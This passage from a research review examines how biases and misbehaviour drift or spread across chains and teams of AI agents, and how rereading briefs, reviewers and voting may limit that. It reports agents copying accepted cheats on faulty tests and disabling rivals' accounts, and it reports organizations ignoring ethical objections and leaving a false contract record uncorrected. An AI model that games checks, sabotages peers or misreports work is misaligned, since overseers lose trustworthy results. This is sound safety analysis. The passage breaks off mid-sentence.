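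Rules also spread to cases they were never meant for. When the berries were dangerous only to Hibbles, 9% of first-generation summaries included an order for Glerks to avoid them, without a reason, and this rose to 44% by the fourth generation. In a further study, the chain began with a rule that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries, again without a reason. The rule survived, with an average final "forbidden" rating of 4.93, but a growing share of participants added their own reason for it. Someone auditing such a rule in a company's files would find a justification next to it and might not realize that an agent had made it up.

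The participants were American adults reading about imaginary creatures, and they could not test the berries themselves. Evidence that AI agents treat each other's writing as binding is more scattered. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village, a project in which agents leave lessons and handoff notes for later versions of themselves. One agent, running on GPT-5.4, observed that an outdated note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents with fixed roles tended to keep following their instructions after conditions changed, instead of asking for new ones.

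Anthropic reports a case in which agents put their own rule above their instructions. Three copies of one model each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents discovered the conflict and agreed to a contest in which the best-performing version would win. The losers then gave up the conversions their users had asked for. The case shows that a rule no human gave them can redirect what agents do, although this rule came from open bargaining between three agents over a few hours, not from drift.

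### Why teams can behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of an organization with a single agent. Ten tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another until one of them wrote a proposal for a client. Each of these tasks resembled a case in which US authorities had acted against a company. Two more tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coders approved each other's code. One was to recommend news articles from a collection where fake stories drew more views, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

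The baseline was a single agent running the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For the consultancy tasks, this agent had a list of the team's roles and had to act out a discussion among them before writing its proposal. Language models then scored every proposal for business value and for ethics, meaning how closely it followed Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, many of whom were poor. The single agent refused to target them and proposed services to improve customers' finances. The organization proposed using postcodes to find low-income customers and automatically offering them refinancing, with paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators. In a shorter account of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the organization scored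 0.8 and 0.35.

Paid human raters saw a similar difference. Without knowing which system had written each proposal, they gave organizations an average ethics score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Only one rater scored each of the 74 proposals. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals score highly on ethics, but this explains only part of the gap. On the original 1–7 scale, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them.

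With Opus 4.1, the organization did behave worse than a single agent. But this is weak evidence that a tendency grew from handoff to handoff, because a single agent had a strong tendency to follow the guidelines, and the organization lost that tendency rather than amplifying it.

After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues blame two other things, the division of tasks and ignored objections. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did those jobs without considering who might be harmed. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the team's documentation that the team would minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. The agent that wrote the code called its ranking a "priority score",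 which would make sense if the list were meant for a fact-checker, so the cause may simply have been a misunderstanding.

Another experiment by Anthropic shows that splitting a task among agents can greatly worsen their decisions even when they have no lean. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, with each agent given only some of the facts. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, so stronger models may lose less accuracy when they split a task.

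An organization can also act against some members' objections by ignoring them, without anyone changing their view. When some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, others did not answer them and left them out of later emails. Suppose each of five agents has a 60% chance of refusing a request, independently of the others. All five will refuse only 8% of the time, so an organization that carries on with whoever is willing will produce a proposal 92% of the time, compared with 40% for a single agent. The least reluctant members will write that proposal.

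If weak dispositions had built up as agents handed work to each other, the organization's layout should have mattered. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with hierarchical, flat or hub-based layouts, and found only small differences between them, except those linked to the share of agents whose instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics. This is only modest evidence against accumulation, since 16 agents who can email each other directly don't necessarily form a longer chain than three. In software teams on the newer Claude Opus 4.5, ethics scores did fall as teams grew from one agent to eight, but larger teams also split the work into smaller pieces, which could also explain the drop.

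The consultancies also got their goals from clients, who asked for profit and growth. The consultancies pursued those goals with fewer scruples than a single agent did, which is a serious fault, but they had not acquired aims of their own.

### Copying a cheat

Imitation can change what a group of agents does much faster than accumulation can. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit the test and to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

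When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked to show whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

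A single example had most of the effect, so this is not slow compounding. One accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and two more raised it only to 94%. More agents rigged their code for the faulty test, but the tenth to do so did nothing worse than the first. Someone reading the handoffs in a compounding chain would see steady growth, but in a copying chain they would see nothing unusual until a sudden jump.

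An accepted cheat gives the next agent a method that works and a sign that the method is allowed. Vaid tried to separate the two by changing only the label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the sign of permission matters. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats but left them on display, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated, so the method matters too.

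Permission could also lead agents to cheat before there was any earlier cheating to copy. The team instructions contained a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%). The sentence therefore accounts for much of the difference between the cheating rates of 7% among lone agents without it and 94% in teams.

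The fairer starting point for a team is 33%, and from there honest examples work almost as powerfully as dishonest ones. Imagine a relay chain in which each agent sees one predecessor's work, then cheats 94% of the time after a cheat and 4% of the time after honest work. The share of cheats would settle at 40%, not much more than 33%. Individual chains would tend to stay honest for long stretches or keep cheating for long stretches. (Vaid measured those rates in teams that saw several colleagues' work, so this is a rough estimate.)

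A record that every agent reads is more dangerous. If each of 16 agents had an independent 33% chance of cheating in the first round, at least one almost certainly would, and nearly all the others could then see and copy the cheating. Amplification here depends on how many agents read the same example, and hardly at all on the length of the chain.

Cheating also spread, though less completely, where agents saw only their neighbours' work. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see unlabelled code from six others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after the same three rounds was 12%.

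The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes similar reasoning by an agent that took part in a real cyberattack in 2026. The agent justified continuing by pointing to what its peers were doing.

### A false record that nobody corrected

Rohit Krishnan's April 2026 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, shows gradual change through handoffs more clearly. Krishnan simulated a service company in which five agents ran operations, finance, customer service, engineering and risk. An important customer, a medical company, had suffered an outage. The contract set a time limit, after which the service company should have opened a review and credited the customer.

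The finance agent's account of the outage mentioned the timing of a release but left out the decision to withhold its approval. The engineering agent worked from that account and did not mention the decision at all. After reading the engineering version, the operations agent changed the job's status to "monitoring". The official record ended up showing the contract's clock as stopped, although the outage had exceeded the limit. Decisive evidence reached all five agents in the fifth round, but they did not correct the record and wrote five more reports that repeated the old account. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift.

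The agents' summaries dropped a cause of the outage, and the omission happened to favour the company. This resembles the missing caveats in the parliamentary reports more than a shared wish to cheat customers. Krishnan also ran the scenario with and without pressure from the company's leaders, and the pressure seemed to make no difference. The post's explanation is that each agent described the outage in terms of its own job, and none considered it their job to reopen the question.

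It took many attempts to find a company that drifted. Agents were cautious when a scenario seemed to invite them to lie about the cause, and they kept the correct severity rating when serious evidence was plainly visible. Early versions also told agents to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, so being honest only required following instructions. Giving every agent the same shared document often prevented drift because the company then behaved, as Krishnan puts it, "like a group editing one note".

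The failed designs suggest that this kind of drift needs evidence that arrives late, agents that see different parts of it, and no common account to check against. Real companies can easily meet those conditions. But because Krishnan kept changing the design until the agents drifted, the result shows that drift is possible and provides little evidence of how common it is. The post also doesn't report how many runs drifted.

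### Testing for an aim

If an organization has an aim, it should pursue that aim across different tasks, keep pursuing it after its members are replaced, and try another route when the first is blocked. None of these studies was designed to test all three criteria, but several test them in part.

The consultancies and software teams in the study by Shen and colleagues consistently favoured business goals over ethics across different tasks. But nearly every task came with a business goal, so the organizations may simply pursue whatever the client wants. To test this, a charity could ask the same consultancy for the most cautious plan possible. If the proposal still put revenue first, the organization would be pursuing something the client had not asked for.

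Vaid tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The habit seems to have largely disappeared at the first handoff.

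Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to replacing the whole staff and so bears on whether a tendency outlasts an organization's members. The table shows how much lower organizations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
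| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In two of the three settings, the problem nearly disappeared with the old members. In the third it stayed the same size, perhaps because dividing that task causes trouble with either model. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organizations, while GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

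This was only half of a replacement test, because every organization started without old templates or records in which a tendency could have survived. Vaid's experiment with notes supplies the other half, since it kept the notes but gave them to another copy of the same model. None of these studies gave an old organization's records to members without the old disposition. The human chains did not test this either, because the new people in each generation presumably shared the same habits of teaching and inference.

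The hardest part to test is whether an organization finds another route to an outcome when one is blocked, partly because individual agents already look for ways around obstacles. In Anthropic's three-language experiment, agents that found others undoing their work disabled their rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Each agent was pursuing a goal it had been assigned, so this behavior isn't evidence of an organizational aim. But if an organization wrote a disposition into its agents' instructions, they might well defend it with the same persistence.

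Vaid's experiments could not show whether agents would look for another route, because cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test. Someone could test this in Krishnan's company by restarting the contract's clock and seeing whether the agents find a new reason to stop it. If they leave it running, inertia alone would explain the false record.

The closest example of agents shifting to other kinds of giveaway when one kind is restricted comes from a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small business in the company's offices run by Claudius, an agent based on a Claude model. Claudius gave too many discounts and free items, so Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both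 meant giving up all the revenue. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

The organization switched to refunds when someone restricted discounts, even though its assigned goal was to make money. From the outside, it looks as if the organization aims to please its customers, but a simpler explanation is that the customers kept asking for favours and, when they could not get a discount, may have asked for a refund instead. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the trial, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was due to the new chief executive.

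Even if the shop had an aim, its members already held it. Claudius had been too generous when it ran the shop alone, and Seymour Cash used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the generosity came from training the models to be helpful. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much like the copies of Claude Opus 4 that had no task. Stricter instructions eventually reduced the discounts and the night-time conversations.

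None of these studies follows a weak disposition all the way from a draft to a rule to an aim. To do that, researchers would need to start with agents whose disposition is weak and already measured, let them write and revise their own templates over many projects, and then apply all three parts of the test to the organization.

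## How far does contact with the original task and the outside world limit drift?

Most working agents can see more than what the previous agent wrote. A planner can reread the brief, look up how long the company's last website took, or run the code to see whether it works. These checks supply information that the chain did not produce and that need not share its lean. Even a weak pull back towards the brief can limit drift. With a one-day lean and full retention, drift levels off at nine days if agents close only a tenth of the gap to the brief at each handoff. On this view, telephone games drift because the experimenters have removed the contact that ordinary work provides.

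How well the reply holds depends on what the agents are in contact with. The original instruction records what the company asked for, so anyone who compares it with the plan can see, for example, that twelve pages have grown to fifteen. Facts about the world can correct a belief about how many days a page takes to build, but not a decision about how many pages to build. Consequences, such as a failed test or a customer complaint, can expose mistakes that nobody thought to check for, but they appear only after someone has acted, and often late. They can also push agents in a particular direction, as when the customers of Anthropic's office shop kept asking for favours.

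### When the brief competes with a colleague's note

An agent can reread the brief and still give it too little weight. In the website example, the agents lean 60:40 towards a custom design, although the brief calls for a template, and pass on notes that are 90% accurate. Suppose each agent now also reads the brief but misreads it 10% of the time.

This greatly reduces drift among samplers, which choose in proportion to their confidence. The long-run share that choose the custom design falls from 60% to 24%, close to the 22% that would choose it after reading only the brief.

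Pickers, which always choose the likelier option, do much worse. A picker that read only the brief would choose the custom design 10% of the time, when it misread the brief. But if it treats the note and the brief as equally reliable, a note for the custom design cancels a brief for the template, and the picker falls back on its own preference for the custom design. It chooses the template only when it reads both as calling for the template. That happens 81% of the time after an agent that chose the template and 9% of the time after one that chose the custom design, so the share of custom designs settles at 68%, even though every agent rereads the brief.

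A small change in how much agents trust the brief and the note would fix this. If they treated their reading of the brief as 94% reliable and the note as 90% reliable, they would follow the brief whenever the two disagreed.

### Drawing from memory and drawing from view

Tamariz and Kirby (2015), in *Culture*, passed drawings down chains of people. Some people reproduced each drawing from memory, while others could look at it as they drew. The drawings became simpler when people worked from memory, but kept their complexity when people could see what they were copying.

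People who copied a drawing while looking at it still introduced random changes, and later people in the chain inherited them. This implies that each person saw the previous drawing, not the first one. The drawings therefore kept their complexity because no one had to copy from memory, not because people returned to the original.

When an agent passes on only a summary, the next agent has to fill in what is missing, much as someone drawing from memory does. Passing on the whole plan is more like keeping the original drawing in view. If the parallel holds, this should weaken the pull towards familiar defaults, which is the directional part of the drift. Random copying errors would still build up until someone compared the plan with the company's brief, so the brief needs to be passed on with the plan. Language models also copy poorly. In tests by Laban and colleagues, each model had the entire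 previous version of a document and still lost or damaged some of the content.

Miton and Morin (2021), in *Graphic complexity in writing systems*, describe the drawing results a little more cautiously, saying that scribbles lose complexity "especially" when people draw them from memory. They also looked for the same trend outside the laboratory by measuring more than 47,000 characters from the world's scripts, and found little evidence that characters become simpler over time. One reason may be that people who use a living script see its letters constantly, but they did not test this.

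### Reminding an agent of its goal

In a long conversation, the original instruction usually stays in the model's context, but it makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads. Dongre and colleagues, who found that divergence levelled off over eight turns in a rewriting task, also tested a more realistic setting. Models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a direct flight. In some conversations, the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

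The reminders reduced the average divergence from GPT-4.1, the reference model, by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their character and goal on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 with reminders. The goal was already in the customers' instructions, so a reminder only made it more prominent.

Reminders did not always help. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated level at which divergence settled from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model, but the level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. In some of the customer conversations, drift resumed after the reminder. These were short conversations with models from 2024, so they show that a reminder can help but not how long the effect lasts.

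### Agents that know the goal but keep what they inherit

Results from much longer runs are less reassuring. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and instructed them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agents then read news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from stakeholders, though none of these told them to switch goals.

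In these runs, contact with the outside world caused the drift, and the original instruction limited it. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, the pressure lowered the share of the budget that went into profitable stocks by 51 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. When the goal was to cut emissions, the fall was 25 to 37 points. More forceful instructions, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced the drift significantly in every model. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

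In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Working alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. The newer models' instructions still included the goal of maximizing profit.

Several newer models now drifted too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved the fund further from its goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering seemed to recognize the right goal but often failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. This setup is close to a handoff in a relay chain, and the results show that testing an agent alone may not reveal how it behaves when it inherits someone else's work.

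Another version of the experiment shows one way drift survives. The fund had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch back to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund until ten steps after the switch was due, and the newer models then took over. Most correctly put the new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. In the drift equation, their per-step bias was close to zero and their retention was high. A website planner would do the same if it added nothing to the plan but kept every interview and spare week that earlier planners had added.

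Some of this may come from unclear instructions. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini went from partial to consistent recovery, though most other models improved little or not at all. They also rewrote an agent's instructions partway through a run, changing its goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. A company that changes its agents' instructions can't assume they will notice the change if their own earlier decisions still make up most of what they read.

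Models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where their instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. In the main takeover test, only Qwen3-235B kept a noticeable amount of the older model's drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a fund. Mistakes may also last longer in a fund, because a bad purchase stays there until someone sells it, while a mistake about a patient's place ends when the patient leaves the queue.

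In the emergency room, the original task also conflicted with feedback from the outside world. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so the consequences of following the instructions pushed agents towards treating the sickest first. That counts as drift in the experiment, although most people would think it an improvement. Whether contact with the world corrects an agent therefore depends on whether its instructions were worth following.

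These takeover tests used a weak predecessor and strong pressure, and the main one started from a single drifted run. They provide little evidence about how fast a slight tendency would grow, and models released since then may recover better. They do show that several models that followed the goal well on their own failed to keep to it after taking over, even with the goal in view.

### Keeping real data when models train on models

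The same question arises when developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. In a relay chain, only the text drifts and the models stay fixed, so an agent can start over by rereading the original brief. Training on drifted text changes the model itself, which can affect every later task. Rereading a brief then won't reliably bring back a rare expression that the model has stopped using.

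The ten-generation experiment by Guo and colleagues lies somewhere between the two. Each generation began with the same base model, and only the training text passed from one generation to the next. Changes therefore lasted only in the text, as in a relay chain, but each new model learned from that text through training.

Guo and colleagues did not test what happens when developers keep real data in the training data. They cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that models can avoid collapse if synthetic text accumulates alongside the real data. But they also cite Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), who found strong collapse even when synthetic text made up a small fraction of the training data. Keeping the real data therefore helps in some conditions but doesn't always prevent collapse. For a relay chain, the nearest equivalent is to keep the original brief in the project's files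 as later drafts accumulate. Agents can then still find the brief, but everything else they read also influences them.

### When outside information starts the lean

Returning to the source can also introduce a bias. In the visa case, Li and colleagues asked a Gemini model about equally qualified salespeople aged 40, 60 and 90, and its preference was split almost evenly, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They then added a sentence to the question: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society."

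With the sentence included, the first agent gave the 40-year-old 0.6, the 60-year-old 0.3 and the 90-year-old 0.1. The second agent changed these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two repeated its numbers. The sentence may well be true, but none of the applicants was applying as an innovator. It affected the numbers because nothing else distinguished the applicants.

The sentence in the question had more effect than the chain itself. Of the total rise of 0.3 in the youngest applicant's share, 0.2 came with the first agent's answer, before any handoff. The second agent added the other 0.1, and the share then stayed the same. Every agent also reread the full question, but this did not remove the lean because the question now contained the sentence, which all four agents mentioned in their reasons.

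This was a single visa case, and the agents may have taken the sentence as a hint about how to choose. The first agent wrote that real visa decisions must not discriminate by age. But ordinary briefs contain similar hints. If the company attaches an article about an ambitious, prize-winning website, each planner that rereads the brief will also read the article.

### What the world does not settle

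Suppose the website planners tend to overestimate how long tasks take and to add tasks that nobody asked for, and each tendency adds one day to the plan at every handoff. At each handoff, they also check the company's time records and close half the gap between their estimates and the real figures. The overestimate left after each check never exceeds one day. The extra work keeps growing and reaches ten days after ten handoffs, because time records don't show which tasks the company needs.

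The plan is now 11 days over the brief instead of 20, and ten of those 11 days are for work that is accurately estimated but unnecessary. Grounding the plan in facts has made it more believable, but the project is still too large. The team will finish building the website almost exactly on schedule, so nobody will have a reason to look back at how the plan grew.

The original brief helps least where its instructions leave room for choice, which is where the agents' dispositions affect the work. A brief that listed every task could prevent this. Results can show that some projects were too large, for example when the company runs out of money. But a company usually builds only one version of its website, so it never finds out whether a smaller one would have served it just as well. A fixed budget would limit the size of the project, but the planners could still spend too much of it on their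 favourite parts.

Several experiments support the idea that use preserves the features it depends on and leaves others free to change. Kirby describes chains of people who learned made-up words for 27 scenes of moving coloured shapes. When they only had to learn the words, the languages shrank over ten generations, in some cases to two words for all 27 scenes. In a later experiment with a different set of pictures, pairs of people also had to use the words to tell each other which picture to choose. Those languages continued to distinguish the pictures, but the original words were replaced by new ones, with one part for the shape and another for its texture.

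*Copying fidelity of functional and non-functional features in ni-Vanuatu children* offers a simpler parallel, using seven-step chains of children building marble runs. On average, a block's shape had a 63% chance of surviving to the end of the chain, compared with 9% for its colour. Shape may have survived more often because it affects whether the marble run works, while colour doesn't. The children may also just have found shape easier to notice or remember.

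Guo and colleagues found something similar in models. In one version of their experiment, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, and the researchers trained the next generation on only the top-scoring 70%. The measure of how systematically form followed meaning ended at 0.48, compared with 0.31 without any selection and 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. Even with selection, the share of regular English verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.87 without it. That makes sense if the selection rewarded clarity, because "wringed" is about as clear as "wrung".

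The investment experiments come closest to showing priorities drift while facts stay accurate. The agents had correct stock data and could look up each company's emissions, so they could invest against their goal without believing anything false about a company. But the drift came from persuasive messages or from a predecessor that had already drifted, not from a weak disposition the agents shared. In Krishnan's simulated company, giving every agent the same document often prevented drift, but the agents were addressing a factual question that evidence could settle, namely what had happened during an outage. None of these experiments measured whether a project's scope keeps growing while its estimates stay correct. That part of the website example is an inference, though it assumes only that the planners share a preference for more work and that nothing they read counts against it.

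## Can checking each step keep a bias from compounding?

A company can put a reviewer between its planners to check each plan against a standard before it moves on. The reviewer may be another agent, a person or an ordinary program. It can reject a plan and make the planner try again, repair the plan, or select the best of several drafts. In the drift equation, rejection limits how large the deviation can get, and repair removes part of it, much as rereading the brief does. Selection is riskier because the reviewer's own preferences help decide which plan moves on, and they can add to the per-step bias.

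A reviewer that approves whatever it receives can't keep a bias from compounding, and the program chairs in Xie and colleagues' experiment came close to doing this. Rejected work also has to be hidden from other agents, because agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

### Measuring from the last version or from the brief

Suppose each planner adds one day to the plan and keeps all the days added before. A reviewer compares each plan with the previous version and rejects any change of more than two days. The reviewer never rejects anything, and after 30 handoffs the plan is 30 days over the brief. If the reviewer instead compared each plan with the original brief, using the same two-day limit, the plan would be rejected at the third handoff.

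Random variation makes only a small difference. If planners add an average of one day per handoff, with a standard deviation of five days, a reviewer who rejects any change of more than ten days in either direction will reject slightly more big increases than big cuts. This lowers the average accepted change to about 0.77 days, but the plan still drifts about 23 days in 30 handoffs. Comparing each version with the previous one misses this slow drift, although it catches sudden jumps and the reviewer has to read only what changed.

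Measuring each plan against the brief doesn't remove the bias either. The third planner can resubmit the plan it inherited, which is two days over the brief and therefore acceptable, and so can every planner after it. The bias keeps the plan at the limit, so in a long chain we should expect every project to drift by the full tolerance. If the reviewer accepts anything up to 110 days, plans with a 100-day brief will tend to end up at 110, and the company's records will show that every plan complied.

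### How picking the best draft adds a lean

Now suppose the planners have no lean at all. At each handoff they write four drafts, whose lengths vary around the previous plan with a standard deviation of σ, and a judge passes on the draft it scores highest. The highest of four random scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with the length of the project, the chosen draft is longer than the average draft by about

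1.03·ρ·σ

If the project lengths in the drafts have a standard deviation (σ) of 5 days and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 with the judge's scores, each handoff adds about half a day. If later planners keep all the added time, the plan has grown by 15 days after 30 handoffs, although nobody who wrote it favoured a longer project. The judge need not favour one either, because a mild preference for plans that look thorough would be enough. A correlation of 0.1 is also hard to notice. Length would explain only 1% of the variation in scores, and a tester would need several hundred scored drafts to distinguish the correlation from chance.

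More drafts make the problem worse, raising the shift to about 0.9 days per handoff when there are 16 to choose from. Selection can also help the company, because a judge that slightly prefers shorter projects (ρ of about −0.19) would cancel a one-day bias toward longer ones among the planners.

Some judges' scores depend on length far more than this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of how wordy responses were had a correlation of 0.87 with word count. The correlation was 0.44 for people rating the same responses, presumably because people also consider whether the words are useful. If those correlations held among four drafts of one plan, a model asked to pass on the least wordy draft would shorten the text by 0.9 standard deviations at each handoff, about twice as much as a person would.

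### A million moves without a mistake

The strongest evidence for checking comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each agent received a winning strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It passed its move and the new position to the next agent, forming a relay chain with more than a million handoffs.

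For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because earlier tests had linked both to confused reasoning. The chain finished the puzzle without a wrong move.

The arithmetic of voting explains how a small model could do this. If each answer is right with probability p, and the only competitor is a single wrong answer, the right one wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

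1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

An agent that is right 99% of the time would usually make a mistake within the first few hundred moves. Requiring a lead of three cuts the error rate per move to about one in a million. The whole chain then has a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long chains remain practical.

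Checking each step works only if the agents' mistakes are largely independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no position that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Before the system discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain. The researchers call such correlated errors an open problem. Their method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one.

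Unlike the puzzle, a website plan often has no single right answer. Suppose each planner has a 60% chance of adding a round of user interviews. If the company takes a vote and requires a lead of three votes, interviews win 77% of the time. With a required lead of ten, they win 98% of the time. The same formula that makes a reliable agent almost perfect also makes a mild preference almost certain to prevail, so voting turns a group of samplers into something close to a picker.

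### Error growth with and without a coordinator

Most office work can't be split into a million moves with known answers, so it matters how well checking works on less structured tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and fixing software. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team, and gave each team the same total text limit as a single agent.

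In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralized teams, a coordinator divided the work and cross-checked the results before merging them. The other teams debated, with or without a coordinator. The table's last column compares failure rates, calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Error factor from logs | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
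|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent team | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralized team | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Debating team | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator and debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the text in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't count wrong answers, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for checking than it seems. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the log-based factor did not significantly predict success. Judged by completed tasks, independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent. A coordinator removed nearly all of that disadvantage but did not make the team better than one agent.

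Centralized coordination reduced some types of error more than others. Agents in independent teams lost track of necessary context in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. Numerical drift, in which rounding and conversion errors accumulate, fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. A coordinator who compares reports can easily see that one of them lacks a departure city, but a slightly wrong figure is harder to notice.

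These teams worked mostly in parallel, not as relay chains. The task most like a relay chain was planning in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on earlier ones. Single agents completed 56.8% of these tasks, centralized teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%. The coordinator helped, but not enough to make up for the harm done by splitting the work. Besides checking work, coordinators assigned tasks and merged answers, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of checking.

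### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when it is right about the things the planner gets wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the joint rate is

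p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

If two agents each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, this would happen 9.8% of the time, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that only to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues inferred 15 models' verdicts from the models' internal activity, and those two correlations are their averages for pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. When they used another method to infer verdicts from the same activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Choosing a more accurate reviewer therefore helps more than choosing one from another company.

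A bigger panel adds surprisingly little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

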